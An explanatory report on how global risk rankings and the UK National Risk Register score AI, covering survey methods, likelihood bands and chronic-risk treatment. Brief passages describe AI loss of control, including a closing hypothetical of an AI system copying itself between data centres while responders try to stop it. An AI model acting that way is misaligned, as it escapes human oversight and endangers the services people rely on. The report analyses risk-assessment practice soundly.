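# How global risk assessments list, rank and build scenarios for AI risks

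## What do risk lists, rankings and scenarios do?

A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, so that people can decide what to prepare for. Most assessments cover a single factory, aircraft or insurance portfolio, but a few cover a whole country or the whole world. The World Economic Forum, the foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, publishes a yearly ranking of global risks. The British government keeps a national risk register, a public list of possible emergencies, each described and scored in a standard format. Government foresight teams write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future could go, and planners test their policies against them.

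Risk lists, rankings and scenarios now cover artificial intelligence (AI) as well as floods, epidemics and wars. The methods come from earlier work on recurring hazards, from Cold War military analysis and from business planning. People disagree about how well they work for a technology that changes from year to year.

### Likelihood, impact and expected harm

Assessors split a risk into *likelihood*, the chance that an event happens within a stated period, and *impact*, the harm it does if it happens. The period matters because a 2% chance in any one year comes to nearly 10% over five. According to the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), British assessors look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Impact is hard to measure because deaths, power cuts and lost income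 do not share a unit. The same guide lists seven dimensions of impact, from human welfare to international order, and the score depends mainly on the most severe consequences.

Where one unit will do, usually money or lives, an assessor can multiply likelihood by impact. The product is *expected harm*, the average loss per year over a very long run of years. Suppose a town on a river faces floods of three sizes:

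| Flood | Chance in any year | Damage | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | £10 million | £1 million |
| Large | 1% | £200 million | £2 million |
| Extreme | 0.1% | £2 billion | £2 million |

The total is £5 million a year, but the town loses nothing in about nine years out of ten and far more than that in a bad year. The total is still useful for some decisions. For example, a flood wall that costs £3 million a year and stops all three floods would pay for itself.

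For other decisions, total expected harm leaves out too much. The large flood and the extreme flood each contribute £2 million to it, though the town might rebuild after the first and not after the second. The total also depends heavily on the chance of the extreme flood, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance is 0.5% a year rather than 0.1%, expected harm rises from £5 million to £13 million. A century of local records could easily fail to show which figure is right, because at either probability a century would probably pass without such a flood.

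### The steps of an assessment

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives five steps that most industries share, drawn from an earlier review by Raz and Hillson: planning, identification, analysis, treatment and monitoring. National assessments follow much the same course, which in plainer terms is to identify, describe, estimate, rank and prepare for risks. Assessors use lists to identify and rank risks, and scenarios to describe and prepare for them. Scenarios also give assessors something definite to estimate.

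Identifying risks produces the list. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials consulted experts in government, universities and industry for the 2023 British register, and each risk had an owner, usually a department, responsible for assessing it. The 2026 edition of the register has 95 entries. If a danger isn't on the list, nobody scores it or plans for it by name.

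Describing a risk means specifying the event its name refers to. Assessors can't estimate how likely "river flooding" is until they know how much flooding is meant, and where. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, an entry in the 2023 edition, therefore specifies a flood at night in a large urban area after two weeks of heavy rain. Water overtops the defences, and homes lose electricity and telephone service for days or weeks. This is a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of a risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes.

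The likelihood and impact scores then apply to that flood, not to flooding in general. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation estimate in finer detail, using event trees, which follow the consequences of a first fault forward, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do something similar by breaking the path from a model's abilities to a real harm into separate, measurable steps. One step might be a language model helping a criminal group find weaknesses in software.

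Assessors can now rank the risks by sorting the list or plotting it on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. But a rank is of little use to the people who have to prepare. They go back to the scenario to find out how many residents to evacuate and how much warning to expect. In the flooding entry, the Cabinet Office lists what the country has ready for such a flood: forecasters who aim to give at least three days' notice, temporary barriers, mobile pumps and more than 100 specialist rescue teams.

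### Scenarios, forecasts and worst cases

In a risk register, a "scenario" is a single bad event with a likelihood attached, while in foresight work it is one of a set of contrasting futures, usually with no likelihood. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, uses the word in the foresight sense and describes five scenarios for the end of the decade. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Estimating the likelihood of each scenario was outside the report's scope.

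A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the same office's manual for officials, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward. A forecaster can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model's account of how the system works stays fixed, and the model becomes less reliable over the longer term as the system changes. In *Scenarios*, his account of planning at the oil company Shell, Wack (1985) objected to presenting such ranges as scenarios. Writing that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel in ten years puts numbers on an obvious uncertainty, but a manager can't learn from it who would push the price up, or why.

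The three also fail in different ways. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen, and anyone can check this by counting. A worst case fails if something worse happens that the assessors should have thought plausible. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) states that its worst cases are not predictions of the most likely outcome, so a mild year would not prove them wrong.

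A foresight scenario is harder to prove wrong. Herman Kahn, an American strategist who helped popularize the method, insisted that it was "not used as a predictive device". *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) argues that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion, if only by bringing out why it is unrealistic. This leaves little to judge a scenario by except its plausibility and whether it helped anyone make a better decision. Kahn had doubts about plausibility too, because many real sequences of events seem plausible now only because they happened.

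In practice, a good scenario includes forecasts. Wack gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it falls, an observer knows the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream some days later. Wack called such foreseeable events predetermined elements, and thought much of a planner's skill lay in distinguishing them from what was still uncertain.

### Why a river is easier to assess than an AI system

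River flooding is among the easiest risks to assess because there is a record of past floods, the cause is fairly stable, and surveyors know how to estimate the cost of the damage. Even for floods, though, the record, the stability of the cause and the cost estimates are all imperfect.

The National River Flow Archive's *NRFA Peak Flow Dataset Version 15 released*, from August 2026, announces flood peaks for 949 river gauges across the UK. For that release, the archive's staff reviewed the full history of 79 of the gauges, almost 3,450 years of data in total, or about 44 years per gauge. That is a short record for studying a flood with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year. Hydrologists therefore pool the records of similar rivers, and the archive recommends 558 of its gauges for this purpose. Such a pool is a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases from which someone can calculate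 a frequency.

The cause of flooding is stable in the sense that rain fills rivers today much as it did in 1970, though climate change makes this less true. The Environment Agency's *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* examines whether flood probabilities have shifted over the 40 to 60 years for which flow data exist. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, also estimates that the number of English properties at risk could rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050. The old record is therefore a somewhat biased guide to the future, but the change is gradual and modellers can adjust for the physical processes behind it. Floods also don't adapt to new defences in the way an attacker might.

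Damage is the most settled of the three. In the Environment Agency's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* (2026), analysts use depth-damage curves, which give the cost of a flood for each type of property and depth of water. They combine these with simulated floods, from frequent to extreme, to estimate annual average damage, which is another term for expected harm. The estimates are £1.1 billion for rivers and the sea and £1.2 billion for surface water. The agency calls these figures highly uncertain. Most places have no records of the rare floods that matter most, so analysts have to simulate them. However, flood assessors are extending a known process to rarer weather.

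How much of this is missing for advanced AI depends on the harm. Cyberattacks have a history, and firms know roughly what some past attacks cost them. The Cabinet Office treats AI as making these attacks faster, more efficient and possible for less skilled people, so an assessor can start with a known frequency and debate how far to raise it. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with control very hard or impossible to regain. There are no past cases of this on a scale that would endanger a whole country, so an assessor who wants a reference class has to borrow one from elsewhere. Whether any borrowed class gives a usable probability is disputed.

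The AI systems that create the risk also change quickly. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, of how long a software task the best models can finish on their own about half the time. The length rose 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office cautions that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. Even with a large allowance for that, incident records from early 2024 describe systems very unlike those of 2026. Flood records become outdated far more slowly. The office had to rewrite the whole evidence base of its 2023 scenarios for the 2026 edition.

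AI has no counterpart to the depth-damage curve used for floods. Nobody can calculate how much harm a given gain in capability will cause, partly because that depends on who uses the system and what defences they meet. Campos and colleagues would like developers to state the risk they will tolerate as probability multiplied by severity, but for now they accept a description of severity in words. Their example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They cite it alongside the American aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The two limits take a similar form, but the aviation limit is based on decades of flight hours and accident reports, while the AI limit would depend largely on expert judgement about each step of the path to harm.

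### Knight's distinction and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic contrast between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is largely unique. His best example was people's opinions about future events, which he thought guide most of what they do. He did not treat the distinction as absolute, since even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by a common feature. Governments use "risk" more loosely, and by Knight's definition a national risk register contains many uncertainties.

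*Deep uncertainty* is a later and broader term. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an outline of methods from the American research institute, uses it for situations where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science extends it to cases where the range of possibilities is unknown. Under RAND's definition, a situation can be deeply uncertain even when every expert is confident, if their estimates conflict and there is no agreed way to choose between them. AI in 2030 fits the description fairly well, because people who expect "Slow Burn" and people who expect "Take-Off" disagree about what drives progress and what might stop it, as well as about the odds.

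### Where the methods came from

Scenario planning began as a way to think about war between nuclear powers, which had no precedent. *Scenario planning*, from SRI, a research institute that helped to formalise the technique, notes that people widely trace it to Herman Kahn's time at RAND. The Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) recounts that by the late 1950s he was the best known of a new group of analysts grappling with the threat of nuclear war. Kahn later wrote that scenarios could, among other uses, serve as artificial "case histories" where real examples were scarce.

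Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and Shell's planners drew on its expertise from 1967, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. Sources disagree on when Shell started scenario planning because they count from different events. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives, begins with an exploratory exercise in 1967. Wack, who was then at Shell's French company and became the method's best-known advocate, recalled that Shell decided to try scenario planning in 1971, extended it in 1972 and recommended it to the whole group in 1973. Shell (2012) dated the fortieth anniversary of its scenarios from 1972, when work began on the first scenarios document. The method is best known for the 1973 oil crisis, which Wack claimed the scenarios had allowed Shell to foresee, though *Ghost in a Shell* is sceptical of that claim.

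Public lists and rankings on a national or global scale came a generation later. The World Economic Forum issued its first Global Risks Report in 2006, and the British government published its first National Risk Register in 2008. The register is the public version of internal government assessments, which began earlier. The latest edition, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. Although the two publications look similar, the Forum now bases its ranking on a survey of respondents' beliefs, while the Cabinet Office uses scores that departments give to written scenarios.

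## Where do global risk rankings place AI, and what do the ranks measure?

Three international surveys published in 2026 rank the harms of AI against other global risks, placing AI anywhere from first to 30th. All three are perception surveys, so the ranks reflect respondents' beliefs rather than measured frequency. The best known is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in January. The United Nations (2024) ran a similar survey and released a second edition in September 2026. The French insurer AXA asks experts and the public about emerging risks every year, and its polling partner, Ipsos, summarised the latest results in *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026).

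| Survey and question | AI's place |
|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: severity over two years | 30th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum: severity over ten years | 5th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum: likeliest global crisis of 2026 | 8th of 33 |
| United Nations, first edition: likelihood and severity to 2050 | 17th of 28 |
| United Nations, 2026 edition: preparedness of international institutions | 24th of 28 |
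| Ipsos and AXA: experts' top emerging risks | 1st |
| Ipsos and AXA: the public's top emerging risks | 2nd |

For preparedness, a low place is bad news. It means that respondents thought international institutions were readier for 23 other risks than for AI.

### How a risk gets on the list

The World Economic Forum gives every respondent the same 33 preselected risks. To count as global, a risk must threaten a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. Respondents may nominate a risk they think is missing, but the published ranking covers only the 33. The organisers made one change for the 2026 edition, renaming "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity". Because the list is nearly fixed, readers can compare one year with the next, but a new danger may go unlisted for some time.

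AI has had its own entry only since the 2024 edition; earlier lists included it under frontier technologies. It placed sixth in the ten-year ranking in 2024 and 2025, and fifth in 2026. In the 2026 edition, it also reached the top ten most likely crises for the coming year for the first time.

The entry is titled "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The Forum defines it as harm to people, firms, ecosystems or economies, whether or not anyone intended it, that results from progress in AI (generative AI included) and related technologies. Most of the other entries list examples, but this one doesn't. It could cover a biased hiring tool or an AI system that escapes human control. People worried about either would score the same entry, so readers can't tell from the scores alone which risk each person had in mind.

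The United Nations (UN) has described its selection in more detail. It drew over 100 candidate risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. The Pardee Center for International Futures, at the University of Denver, then defined each risk, read the literature on its causes and outcomes, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and analysed its impact. A candidate made the shortlist if its probability was more than negligible and it would do significant harm to both people and ecosystems. More than 20 technical specialists from UN bodies reviewed the shortlist, and two committees of senior officials under the Secretary-General approved the final 28.

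Researchers therefore estimate likelihood when they decide which risks belong on the UN's list, and respondents later give their opinion of it. A list that begins with published reports also tends to omit whatever those reports overlooked. The UN tried to correct for this with consultations and red-team exercises, in which people look for faults in a draft.

The UN's result for AI is close to the Forum's. Its entry, "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies", is defined in very similar words, though it does give examples, including inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation. But inequality and misinformation also have their own entries, so a respondent could count the same harm twice, or leave it out of the AI score because it appears elsewhere. AXA's category combines AI with "big data". Neither the Forum nor the UN lists loss of control separately.

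### How answers become ranks

In its main question, on severity, the Forum asks respondents to estimate the "likely impact" of each risk over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). It then ranks the risks by their simple average. AI's average score was 3.50 for the two-year horizon and 5.28 for the ten-year horizon, and it rose more places between the two rankings than any other risk.

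Respondents don't have to state a probability, and they must decide how much likelihood should count when they rate "likely impact". A respondent might believe that an AI disaster within two years would be catastrophic but has only a 1% chance of happening. That person could reasonably answer 7, based on the harm if it happened, or 1 or 2, after allowing for the odds.

Averages also hide disagreement. If 50 of 100 respondents answer 7 and the other 50 answer 1, the mean is 4, the same as if all 100 had answered 4. A government could prepare for a moderate problem if everyone had answered 4. With the split panel, that plan would match nobody's beliefs, and the government would do better to find out why half the respondents expect a catastrophe.

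The two panels may also differ greatly in the harm they expect. The Forum doesn't define how many lives or how much money each step on the scale represents. If each step meant ten times as much harm as the one below, a score of 1 would mean 1 unit of harm, a 4 would mean 1,000 and a 7 a million. The divided panel would then expect about 500,000 units on average and the united panel 1,000, though both have a mean score of 4.

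Real respondents disagreed about AI, though they weren't split that cleanly. The Forum publishes the distribution of answers for this risk, and each score from 1 to 7 received at least 2% of the answers at both time horizons.

For its other ranking, the Forum asks respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, and counts the picks. A small but very worried group affects this count far more than it would affect an average score. About 50 of the 1,302 respondents (4%) picked AI, which was enough for eighth place because almost half the risks on the list drew 1% or less. This is how AI could rank eighth here and only 30th for severity over two years, where most respondents gave it a low or middling score.

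Ranks can also make small differences look large. In the ten-year ranking, AI came fifth with a mean score of 5.28, and geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals) came 19th with 4.57. They are 14 places apart but differ by only about 0.7 of a point on a seven-point scale.

The UN bases its importance score on two ratings. Respondents first rate how likely each risk is to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from 1 for "extremely unlikely" to 7 for "extremely likely", and then how severe the impact would be if it happened, whereas the Forum covers both judgements in a single question. The UN combines the ratings into one number, which in the first edition ran from 23.4 for events in space, such as solar flares, to 37.2 for inaction on climate change. Two ratings out of 7 can add up to at most 14, so the UN evidently multiplies them, for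 a maximum of 49. AI scored 31.0, about what two answers of 5.6 would give.

Multiplying likelihood by severity resembles the calculation of expected harm, but the inputs are points on an opinion scale. A 6 for likelihood doesn't mean twice the chance of a 3. Different views of a risk can also produce the same score. Someone who gives AI 7 for likelihood and 4 for severity might be thinking of fake images that are already everywhere, while someone who gives it 4 and 7 might be thinking of a possible catastrophe, but both produce a score of 28. Scores in the middle of this ranking are also close together, and 1.4 more points would have moved AI from 17th to 11th.

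The UN also asks about preparedness, which the other rankings in the table leave out. Respondents rate how well multilateral institutions can identify a risk before it becomes a serious threat, reduce its likelihood, and limit the damage, and the UN averages the three ratings. Each person rates only five randomly assigned risks, so about 200 people assessed each one in the first edition. AI scored 4.1, against 4.3 for all risks together. Nearly all of the gap came from identification, where AI scored 4.2 and the average was 4.7. Its other two ratings were close to average.

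AI tied with two other technological risks for 21st place on preparedness in the first edition. It ranked 24th in the second, according to *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The concentration of power through technology ranked 22nd and a breakdown of cybersecurity 26th. AXA's experts were even more pessimistic about governments. Ipsos found that 9% of those who put AI in their top risks thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and only 3% did in Europe.

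### What the World Economic Forum expects AI to do

Readers of the Forum's report can't tell from a rank which harms respondents had in mind. For that, they have to turn to the chapter "AI at large", which draws on the survey and on interviews and workshops with experts. The chapter covers worst cases over the next decade and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

The first concern is work. The Forum cites one estimate that labour-market changes will create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. It also cites a much more pessimistic one, in which AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and pushes unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In the bad scenario, productivity and unemployment rise together. Owners of capital and highly skilled workers take most of the gains, while cities that depend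 on office work decline as industrial towns did.

The second concern is how society would change if people had less to do. The Forum suggests that a generation without work could lose its sense of purpose, even with a universal basic income. Convincing fakes could also make it impossible to agree on basic facts. In the same part of the chapter, the Forum calls loss of control the "ultimate threat" to societies. It expects this loss to be gradual, if it comes, as AI systems take over functions in the economy and government that people used to perform. Companies that use AI to develop further AI might also stop understanding how their own systems work.

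The third is war. An automated warning system could mistake a missile test for an attack and provoke an adversary's AI into responding before any leader can act. The Forum also fears that small groups will use AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

The chapter is broad, and much of it concerns harms that the survey ranks separately, such as unemployment, misinformation, armed conflict and biological weapons. Respondents who read the list literally would have left those harms out of their AI score, while those who followed the chapter's broader usage would have included nearly everything. The survey doesn't show how many respondents read it each way.

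### Why AI comes first in one survey and 30th in another

AI's rank depends heavily on the time horizon. The Forum gave the same panel the same definition and scale, and AI moved 25 places when the period changed from two years to ten. Of the respondents, 32% expected a calm or stable technological outlook over two years, and 18% expected one over ten. In the first UN survey, 42% of respondents thought that AI and frontier technologies would do significant harm to a large part of humanity within one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk.

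A long horizon doesn't guarantee AI a high rank. The UN's likelihood question runs to 2050, yet AI came 17th in the first edition, behind several problems that respondents could already see. Harm that has already begun is easy to rate as extremely likely, and in that survey 70% said that inaction on climate change was already causing harm, while 64% said the same of large-scale pollution.

How the list separates risks can also affect AI's rank. The Forum says respondents may have ranked AI low over two years because they see the danger as distant, or because they see it as "a segment of other more current risks". The second explanation is plausible because the entries most closely linked with AI ranked higher over the same period, with misinformation second, cyber insecurity sixth and unemployment 13th.

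Merging related categories could move AI from eighth place to second among the likeliest crises of 2026, without any change in respondents' views of the danger. In the survey, 7% of respondents picked misinformation, 4% picked AI and 3% picked cyber insecurity. A single entry that kept all of those votes would have had 14% and tied with armed conflict for second place. That is an upper limit, because people also spread falsehoods and break into computers without AI, and some of those respondents would have chosen something else if the entries had been merged.

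AXA's list also divides related risks. Ipsos shows cyber risks fourth among experts, separate from AI and big data. However, neither misinformation nor unemployment appears in the experts' top ten, and some people may choose the combined AI and big data category mainly because they worry about the collection of personal data. The survey is also about "emerging" risks, and that word describes AI better than it describes pollution or war. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, 54% considered it rapidly emerging.

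The panels differ as well. The Forum recruits from its own network. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and responses from people who finished in under two minutes or answered only the questions about themselves. Of those, 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk. Business supplied 38% of the panel, academia 24%, civil society 13%, and governments and international organisations 10% each. In the first UN survey, the private sector made up less than a tenth of the 1,111 respondents, and civil society organisations and risk experts made up nearly three-quarters. Both panels are broad by design. Other studies have asked AI specialists about their own field, including a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons.

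Where respondents live probably has some effect on AI's rank too. AI was among the top ten risks for the UN's respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and in North Africa and Western Asia, but not for those in Europe and North America. More than half of the Forum's panel lives in Europe or North America, and the Forum weights every respondent equally in its global ranking. A panel with more members in Asia might have ranked AI higher.

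A second survey in the Forum's own report supports that guess. In the Executive Opinion Survey, over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries, including Germany and Kuwait, and in the top five in 20. Its average rank was as high as fourth in South-Eastern Asia. The Forum's main panel ranked AI 30th over the same two years, but that panel scored every risk for the whole world, while the executives chose a few threats to one country.

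The surveys were also taken at different times. The Forum collected its answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025, more than a year before AXA published its results. Ipsos reports that AI has since risen in AXA's series from fourth to first among experts and from seventh to second among the public. AXA's experts ranked AI fourth in 2025, close to the fifth place the Forum's panel gave it over ten years. Surveys from about the same time therefore differ mostly in how they rank AI over the next two years.

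### Do the ranks follow the news?

Some of the movement in these rankings is hard to explain except as respondents reacting to the news. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first in the Forum's two-year ranking after a year of trade disputes. Over the same horizon, respondents scored every environmental risk as less severe than they had the year before. Eco-Business' *Geoeconomic conflict overshadows climate in WEF risk report* describes those risks as "crowded out by more immediate geopolitical and economic fears".

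In any ranking, one risk can't rise without another falling. That doesn't explain why environmental risks also received lower scores, since respondents could have given tariffs and floods a 7 each. The Forum calls the change an absolute shift away from concern about the environment. Yet the same respondents still ranked extreme weather first for the next ten years. They seem to have been preoccupied with other concerns in the short term, and there is little sign that they had learned anything reassuring about the climate.

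Between the two editions of the UN survey, the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks fell more than that of any other risk. The United Nations comments that, six years after Covid-19, "attention has shifted", but the passage of time does not in itself make another pandemic less likely. Respondents had also been slow to recognise the risk before Covid-19. In January 2020, infectious diseases were not among the Forum's ten likeliest risks.

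AI's rise is harder to judge. The UN says that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply" between its two editions. Ipsos attributes the jump in the AXA survey to the speed at which AI is changing economies and societies, and to uncertainty about the effects. AI was in the news, but the systems had also become much more capable. Someone who raised their score because of those new capabilities was responding to evidence, but they can't be distinguished from someone who had simply read more headlines in a survey that records only the new score.

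The organisers reply that they are measuring perception. The Forum says in the preface to its report that it "does not offer predictions" but a range of possible futures, to help prevent or manage them. The UN accepts that technical risk assessments are important, but argues that perceptions also matter because they shape priorities and determine which policies people will support. On that view, a survey is still useful if it records concern about pandemics fading as the news moves on, because a health minister who needs money for vaccine stockpiles would want to know that concern has faded.

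This is a good defence of running the surveys, but it doesn't fit all of their questions. Some ask for predictions, such as which risk is most likely to cause a crisis in 2026, or how likely a risk is to harm a large part of humanity by 2050. Some of the answers are fairly easy to check. For example, 36% of respondents to the 2026 UN survey expected a large-scale war within one year, according to Xinhua. Answers about AI are harder to check, because AI will have some negative consequence in almost any year, and the Forum sets no threshold for when such consequences amount to a "material crisis".

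If the ranks reflect concern, they are also of limited use to governments. The Forum's panel ranked AI one place above shortages of food and water over a ten-year horizon, but a finance ministry can't conclude from this that AI should get more money. The severity scores don't measure what it would cost to reduce either risk or how much difference the spending would make.

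## How do national risk registers handle AI?

National risk registers list separate events, such as a pandemic or a nationwide power cut. AI doesn't fit this format well because it is a technology with many uses and possible harms. The British government has responded by leaving AI out of its main list and telling departments to consider it when they assess other risks.

### How one risk gets its score

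In 2026 the Cabinet Office added a cyberattack on water infrastructure to the British register, after reports of attacks on the water sector. This entry is worth following because AI could affect its score.

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs would normally own this risk. To write the reasonable worst-case scenario, its officials have to decide how many customers lose their supply and for how long. The Cabinet Office warns that an outage affecting hundreds of thousands of customers or lasting for weeks may overwhelm the standard response, and that officials might then consider evacuation. Such an outage calls for very different plans from one that ends overnight.

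The owners then estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once within the assessment period, which is two years instead of five for a malicious risk such as this one. For floods and accidents, officials rely on data, models and expert analysis. For malicious risks, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three judgements into one percentage.

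AI affects at least two of those judgements. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. But in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations, which amounts to greater capability. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also warns about vulnerability, since attackers can use AI to find old weaknesses in organisations that have spent too little on security. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period officials consider for this entry.

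The owners also score the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of the seven dimensions of impact and combine these scores into an overall score. The likelihood bands below apply to the 2025 and 2026 editions. The deaths and costs are examples the government published in 2025.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
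| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials have to be very precise to place risks in the lower likelihood bands. British intelligence analysts use a verbal scale on which any likelihood up to 5% is a "remote chance", and officials have to divide that category into three.

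Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scores, looking for uncertainties and inconsistencies. Officials plot the result on the risk matrix, and in the full entry they add lines on either side of the point to show their uncertainty. These lines can be long. For another new entry, digital resilience failure, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Together, these ranges cover nine of the matrix's 25 cells.

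The government wants the common scale to allow like-for-like comparison, but it assesses the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents over five. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. An attack and an accident can therefore have the same likelihood score even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in a given year.

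### Is there a minimum likelihood?

The British system now uses a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, welcomed the change from two years in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023). Some descriptions of the system give the earlier two-year horizon as a condition for entry, along with a likelihood of at least 1 in 100,000.

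The methods that the UK government published in 2023 and 2025 don't set a minimum likelihood for including a risk. The lowest likelihood band covers anything under 0.2%. Officials exclude "highly unlikely variations" when they write a scenario, but they don't define that phrase numerically. To be included, a risk must have a substantial effect on the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Internal guidance for the classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, could contain a numerical minimum. Under the published rules, though, a low probability alone wouldn't exclude AI.

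### Why AI is a chronic risk

AI has no entry of its own because the government restricts the register to acute risks, which are discrete, time-limited events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuing problems that wear down security, the economy or ways of life over years. In 2023 the Cabinet Office listed AI among the chronic risks, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The 2020 register included chronic risks, but officials dropped them from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public version that followed.

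The UK government then developed a separate method for chronic risks. The first public result, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, came out in July 2025 and covers 26 risks. Officials reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. They considered probabilities less useful for systemic, long-lasting problems, so the AI entry has no likelihood or impact score.

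Officials discuss a broad range of harms from AI, including biased outputs, corrupted training data, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, a smaller tax base and an arms race between countries. They connect AI to two acute risks: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, the latter because someone might use AI to design a bioweapon. They warn that AI progress could outpace safety measures, but they don't name loss of control as a risk.

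The government encourages organisations to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios about how they might interact. In its example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, firms try to hire more cyber specialists, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many firms exposed. Participants trace the consequences over 20 years and choose three priorities for action. This exercise could easily reveal a weakness that a firm had missed, but it gives a minister little help in deciding whether AI deserves more money than the other 25 risks.

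The analysis will also date quickly. The government says the computing power that developers use to train AI models doubles every three to four months, but it plans another analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could mean a gap of about four years.

AI remained a chronic risk in the 2026 edition of the register, but it now has more influence on the other entries. At every update, the owners of acute risks must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with and worsen their own. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links three of the seven new entries (cyberattacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems) to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

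### The case for the government's choice

The best argument for this arrangement is that the register is for people who respond to emergencies, and much of what they need to prepare depends on the consequences rather than the cause. A hospital that loses power in an attack needs generators whether or not the attacker used AI. The government aims for a representative set of risks rather than a complete list, so that planners can build capabilities that work across many emergencies.

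A separate AI entry would also overlap with the entries for cyber and biological attacks, so readers might count the same attack twice, as respondents to the global surveys may have done. And officials would have to choose one specific disaster out of many possible ones, because "an AI disaster" is too vague to score.

However, this makes it hard to see the total effect of AI. Suppose ten different attacks each have a 6% chance of happening within two years, and AI doubles each chance to 12%. All ten stay in the 5–25% band, so none moves on the matrix. Yet if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 46% to 72%.

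The attacks listed in the UK register may not be independent, because a single AI model or software flaw could make several possible at once, and the emergency services might then have to deal with them together. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *National Security* that the government encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update. The public matrix still plots most entries separately. It combines some sensitive ones, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, into a single averaged point, which makes changes in any one of them harder to see.

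### Where loss of control belongs

The argument from consequences is weakest for loss of control. If an AI system were copying itself between data centres, responders would have to find and stop the copies without shutting down hospitals that relied on the same computers. Plans for floods and blackouts would help them deal with the damage but not end the incident.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied that the government keeps all entries under review and already covers AI as a chronic risk, but he didn't say yes or no. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register. He gave no scores for them, so readers can't use his answer to compare them with a pandemic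 or a power cut.

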